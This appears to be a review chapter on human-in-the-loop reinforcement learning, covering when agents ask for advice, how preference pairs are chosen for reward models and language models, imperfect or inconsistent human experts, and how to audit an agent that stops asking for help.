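If the reward model predicts total rewards of 3 and 2 for two clips, it gives a 73% probability that the person will prefer the first. If the person chooses the second, training raises that clip's predicted reward relative to the first's. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's predictions as its reward. A person can often judge a movement they could not perform, so the agent may become better at the task than the person who judged it.

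### Asking for advice when unsure

RCMP, the method that measures disagreement among value estimates, uses the expert's advice only to choose actions, and learns from the results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the network has five output heads, and the agent asks for advice when the variance across them exceeds a fixed threshold.

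The first test was a small grid with holes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into a hole, and on any square next to a hole it had a 25% chance of falling in whatever it did. The expert followed the best possible policy and could give advice on up to 700 steps. The agent using RCMP learned faster than one that received advice at random moments, and did about as well as one using importance advising. Importance advising uses Torrey and Taylor's measure of a state's importance, and it needs an expert who has a Q-function and watches the whole time. Both alternatives used all 700 steps of advice, while the RCMP agent stopped asking early in training.

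The second test was the video game Pong, where another trained agent was the expert. RCMP did better than both alternatives and again used less advice. The evidence is weaker here, because Da Silva and colleagues ran each method only 20 times and plotted 60% confidence intervals, which are much narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

An earlier method, active deep Q-learning from 2018, combines the replay buffer with the extra loss described above. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues tested it in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* on the same four control tasks that Nuttall later used, but included random asking. The expert answered each request with up to five consecutive actions. The agent asked when its uncertainty was high compared with its recent steps, for example in the top 10%, so the designers did not need a fixed threshold for a score that kept changing during training.

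Some agents had ten output heads and measured uncertainty by comparing the action probabilities the heads implied. Others used a "noisy" network, which learns how much random variation to add to its last layer, and measured uncertainty as the resulting variance in the value of the best action. The table gives the median number of training steps, over 20 runs, needed to solve each task.

| Task (advice budget) | Ten heads: no advice | Random | When unsure | Noisy network: no advice | Random | When unsure |
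|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (200) | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Acrobot (100) | 57,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Mountain Car (500) | 210,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 | 190,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander (3,000) | 260,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 | 355,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

With the ten-headed network, the agent that asked when unsure always learned fastest, but most of the gain came from the advice itself rather than its timing. On Mountain Car, random advice saved 110,000 steps, and asking when unsure saved another 15,000. With the noisy network, timing made a very large difference on Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but on Mountain Car the agent that asked when unsure took longer to learn than the one with no advice. The benefit of asking when unsure depended on both the task and the uncertainty score.

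### Asking when progress stalls

An agent can use its performance, rather than its uncertainty, to decide when to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* proposed one such method, SPARQ, in 2025. SPARQ asks for help if performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It also has a total query budget and a pause after each request. A pause of nine steps, for example, limits the agent to one request every ten steps. In principle, tracking performance can catch an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing, which an uncertainty score cannot.

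In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube from a random place on a table. All the agents trained for 50,000 steps.

| Rule | Success | Share of request budget used | Return after subtracting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ did about as well as constant asking with half the requests, but so did random asking, which had a slightly higher return than SPARQ. The paper attributes this to the task being so simple that help was about equally useful at many moments. It also reports that SPARQ spread its requests more evenly and learned more steadily, but the paper tested only this one task. Constant asking had the highest return because each request subtracted only 0.05 points, so the agent had little reason to ask less often.

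The stall rule also has a flaw. An agent that has mastered its task stops improving, so SPARQ still made occasional requests after reaching 100% success. The paper suggests switching requests off once the success rate has stayed high for a while.

### Choosing which clips to compare

An agent produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so designers have a large pool to choose from when they ask people which behaviour they prefer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. They could choose one clip, call the pair a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took about an hour. That was enough for simulated robots to do nearly as well as they did with the true reward.

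The system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. Before each round of questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives a simple version of this score. If a share p of the models predicts that the person will prefer the first clip, the disagreement is

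p(1 − p)

It is zero if all the models agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. With only three models, it can only be 0 or 2/9, so it gives a very coarse ranking.

A vote also doesn't show how sure each model is. Suppose four models give the first clip in one pair a 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% chance of winning, and the first clip in another pair a 51%, 51%, 49% and 49% chance. The disagreement is 0.25 for both pairs, but by every model's prediction, an answer about the second pair would be almost a coin toss. Information gain, the alternative in the same paper, distinguishes the two pairs. Like ASK's epistemic score, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the first pair and almost zero for the second.

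Christiano and colleagues compared choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random, and reported that in some tasks using disagreement "actually impairs performance". They used simulated answers that always matched the true reward, so human error cannot explain the result. They called their disagreement score a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answer instead.

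When the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. Asking new questions throughout training corrects this, even if the system picks the clips at random, because each round covers the agent's latest behaviour.

Later work on robots found the same uneven benefit. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that selecting pairs by disagreement helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference in others. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues trained agents on the preferences of several teachers with conflicting goals. They chose pairs at random because selecting them by entropy brought only a modest gain.

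### Active and random selection for language models

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train language models, with pairs of written answers instead of clips. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preferences without a separate reward model. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and learned to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Other models, up to GPT-5, judged the answers in place of humans.

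The active method first kept the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then took the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in estimated quality. It did not win significantly more comparisons than random selection, and each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one unstable case, when Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. Oh, Lee and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters. The method's second step favours pairs with a clear winner, so the study provides little evidence about questions on close calls.

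Other recent studies report large savings, though usually from more than the choice of questions:

- Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their method models uncertainty about the reward and uses it to direct exploration, but it also updates the models as answers arrive and changes the training signal. The comparison was with a model trained on a fixed set of labels, so the tenfold saving is not due to question selection alone.
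- Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, needed as little as one sixth of the labels to match fixed methods of collecting data. Their two new selection rules prefer pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because such pairs are useful for training.
- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does use a form of uncertainty sampling, and reports consistent improvements over existing selection methods, including in the accuracy of the reward model.

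These results are consistent with the finding that random selection is hard to beat, because the methods differ in what they select and what they train. They also show that the label "active" is too broad to predict a gain. A developer would need to test a particular rule against random selection, with everything else held constant.

### Why the most uncertain question can be a poor one

Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on *outliers*. Suppose the delivery robot is completely unsure what to do at a fallen Christmas tree, which it meets once a year, and slightly unsure at a junction it passes 50 times a day. With uncertainty sampling, the robot asks about the tree because it is more unsure there. But if an answer saves 20 points each time it meets the tree and 1 point each time it passes the junction, asking about the tree saves 20 points a year, while asking about the junction saves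 50 points a day.

Recent theory supports weighting uncertainty by how much it matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some established exploration strategies can query people inefficiently, and instead targets uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. To choose which recorded actions people should score, SURE, a method from *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), combines uncertainty with an estimate of whether good policies are likely to reach a situation. It needed fewer labels than other selection rules across a variety of tasks.

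Some questions have no useful answer. Christiano and colleagues warned their human judges that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen, where nobody could tell how well it was doing. Their system discarded every "can't tell" answer, so the person had spent several seconds on a question that gave the reward models no new information. The models' predictions for the pair still differed, so a similar pair could come up again. If the answers are mostly noise, choosing better questions won't help much. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

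Questions asked together can also be *redundant*. If the robot sends its 20 most uncertain images to the operator at the end of the day, all 20 may show the same plastic sheeting, and the first answer would remove most of the doubt about the other 19. The robot could retrain after every answer, but this is slow with a large network. Alternatively, it can choose uncertain images that differ from each other, or choose images at random, which usually gives some variety without extra computation.

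When a reward model has learned from too few human answers, its uncertainty is a poor guide to what to ask next. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied the number of random comparisons a simulated running robot received before it began selecting comparisons on which its reward models disagreed. Selection beat random choice in every case, but its advantage was largest after 50 initial comparisons and smaller after 25 or 100. The paper's likely explanation is that 25 were too few to make the models' disagreement informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selection. Active selection is therefore most useful between these extremes, but designers seldom know in advance where that range lies.

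### Experts who err, refuse or charge different prices

Most of these experiments assume an ideal expert. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) list four assumptions behind this ideal: the expert is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available and charges the same for every question. They drop all four, so the learner has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

Suppose the delivery robot can ask a remote operator, who always answers and charges 5 points, or the building manager, who answers 60% of the time and charges 20 points for each attempt. A right answer is worth 100 points in later deliveries, and a wrong one loses 100. The operator is right about blocked corridors 80% of the time, and the manager is right 98% of the time. The expected gains are

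Operator: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 − 5 = 55

Manager: 0.60 × (0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100) − 20 = 37.6

The robot should ask the operator. But if the question is which doors are fire exits, and the operator is right only 55% of the time, asking the operator gains only 5 points and the manager becomes the better choice. The robot could also ask three operators the corridor question and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time and the gain rises to about 64 points. If they all look at the same blurred image, their errors are not independent, and the extra 10 points used to ask two more operators may be wasted.

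These accuracies are unknown at first. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates each person's accuracy while choosing which questions to ask. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* treats the choice of expert as a partially observable decision process, in which the hidden state is whether the answers collected so far are correct.

The same idea applies to preference questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind them, describes models that give each person a parameter β for how reliably they choose the better option:

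P(chooses the better clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·difference in reward))

When the rewards of two clips differ by 1, a person with β = 3 chooses the better clip 95% of the time, and a person with β = 0.3 only 57% of the time. The first person's answer gives much more information about the reward, so the value of a question depends on who answers it. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler correction, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, which limits how far one mistaken answer can change the reward model.

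The kind of error an expert makes matters as well as its frequency. Chen and colleagues gave their agent different experts in the Lunar Lander task. The agent learned slowly and ended with a lower score when the expert acted at random 40% of the time and perfectly otherwise. It ended up nearly as good as with a perfect expert when the expert was consistent but had not fully learned the task. The agent could improve on the consistent expert's advice through its own experience.

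### Inconsistent timing and inconsistent corrections

When people decide for themselves when to take over, their timing is also a kind of answer. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent this timing is. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

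Delays in human reactions matter for methods that treat an intervention as a sign of failure. In GAINS, the robot earns 10 points for success and loses 1 point on the step just before a person takes over. If the person takes over three seconds late, the penalty applies to the wrong action. The same action in the same situation can therefore lead to very different returns, and an ordinary Q-function estimates only their average.

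GAINS instead learns the whole spread of possible returns. It drops the highest estimates during training to avoid overestimating returns, then chooses actions by the average of the lower part of the spread. Suppose action A has ten equally likely return estimates, six of 10 and four of 1, while all ten estimates for action B are 6. A has the higher average, 6.4 against 6, but its lowest seven estimates average 4.9, against 6 for B. The robot therefore chooses B, which is less likely to end in an intervention.

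In simulation, GAINS clearly beat four earlier methods on the two hardest of four tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. Another method did about as well on the two easier tasks. On real robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. The simulated results are better evidence about imperfect timing than about imperfect actions, because people decided when to step in but trained programs supplied the corrections. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had used GAINS to train those programs for the two hardest tasks.

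Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, address inconsistency in people's corrections. In their robot, a large pretrained model proposes movements and a small network learns to adjust them. When a person corrects a proposal, the system stores the proposal and the correction. A third network learns to predict the correction for each joint and how much people's corrections vary.

These predictions limit how far the robot's action a may stray from the predicted human action h:

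(1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

Here D is the number of values in the action, σᵢ is the predicted spread of the corrections for value i, and ε is a fixed limit. In a phone-charging task, the actual spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint. The robot therefore stays close to the human where corrections agree and has more freedom to find what works where they vary.

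The table compares BEE with the pretrained model alone and with RLT, which learns from human corrections without modelling how consistent they are. BEE and RLT both received about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and the same number of further practice episodes.

| Task | Success: pretrained model | RLT | BEE | Human control in training: RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a phone | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
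| Hanging up a snack bag | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

RLT made the phone-charging robot worse than before training, although it reached 97% with about three times as much practice. When Zhao and colleagues removed the correction model and had the robot copy the raw corrections, success on the snack task fell sharply. This supports their view that the corrections were too inconsistent to copy directly. The estimates of consistency are less reliable where people have made few corrections, which is also where the robot has the least guidance. The method has not yet been tested with several operators who correct in different ways.

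### When the agent asks less and less

RCMP stopped asking for help because its five value estimates had converged. Its performance also improved in those tests, a sign that it had learned the task. But value estimates that learn from the same experience can also converge on a wrong value. The agent that ran past the coin was confident because its training had always rewarded running to the wall. An expert who gives the same wrong answer every time also lowers the doubt score, because all the networks learn the same mistake.

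Suppose two delivery robots each make 1,000 decisions a day, and both cut their requests from 100 a day to 10. The first makes 5 mistakes in the 990 decisions it now takes alone and the second makes 80, so their identical ask rates don't show which robot decides better. The ask rate is even less informative under the rule that Chen and colleagues used, because it stays about the same however good or bad the agent becomes.

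To tell the robots apart, someone has to check decisions that the robots did not ask about. An operator who reviews 100 of these at random from each robot can expect about 0.5 mistakes from the first and 8 from the second. Showing that a robot is very reliable takes longer. If 300 random checks find no mistake, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At two minutes each, those checks take ten hours. The result applies only to the policy and conditions that were checked, so the operator would have to start again if the builders put up a new partition or the robot learned a new policy.
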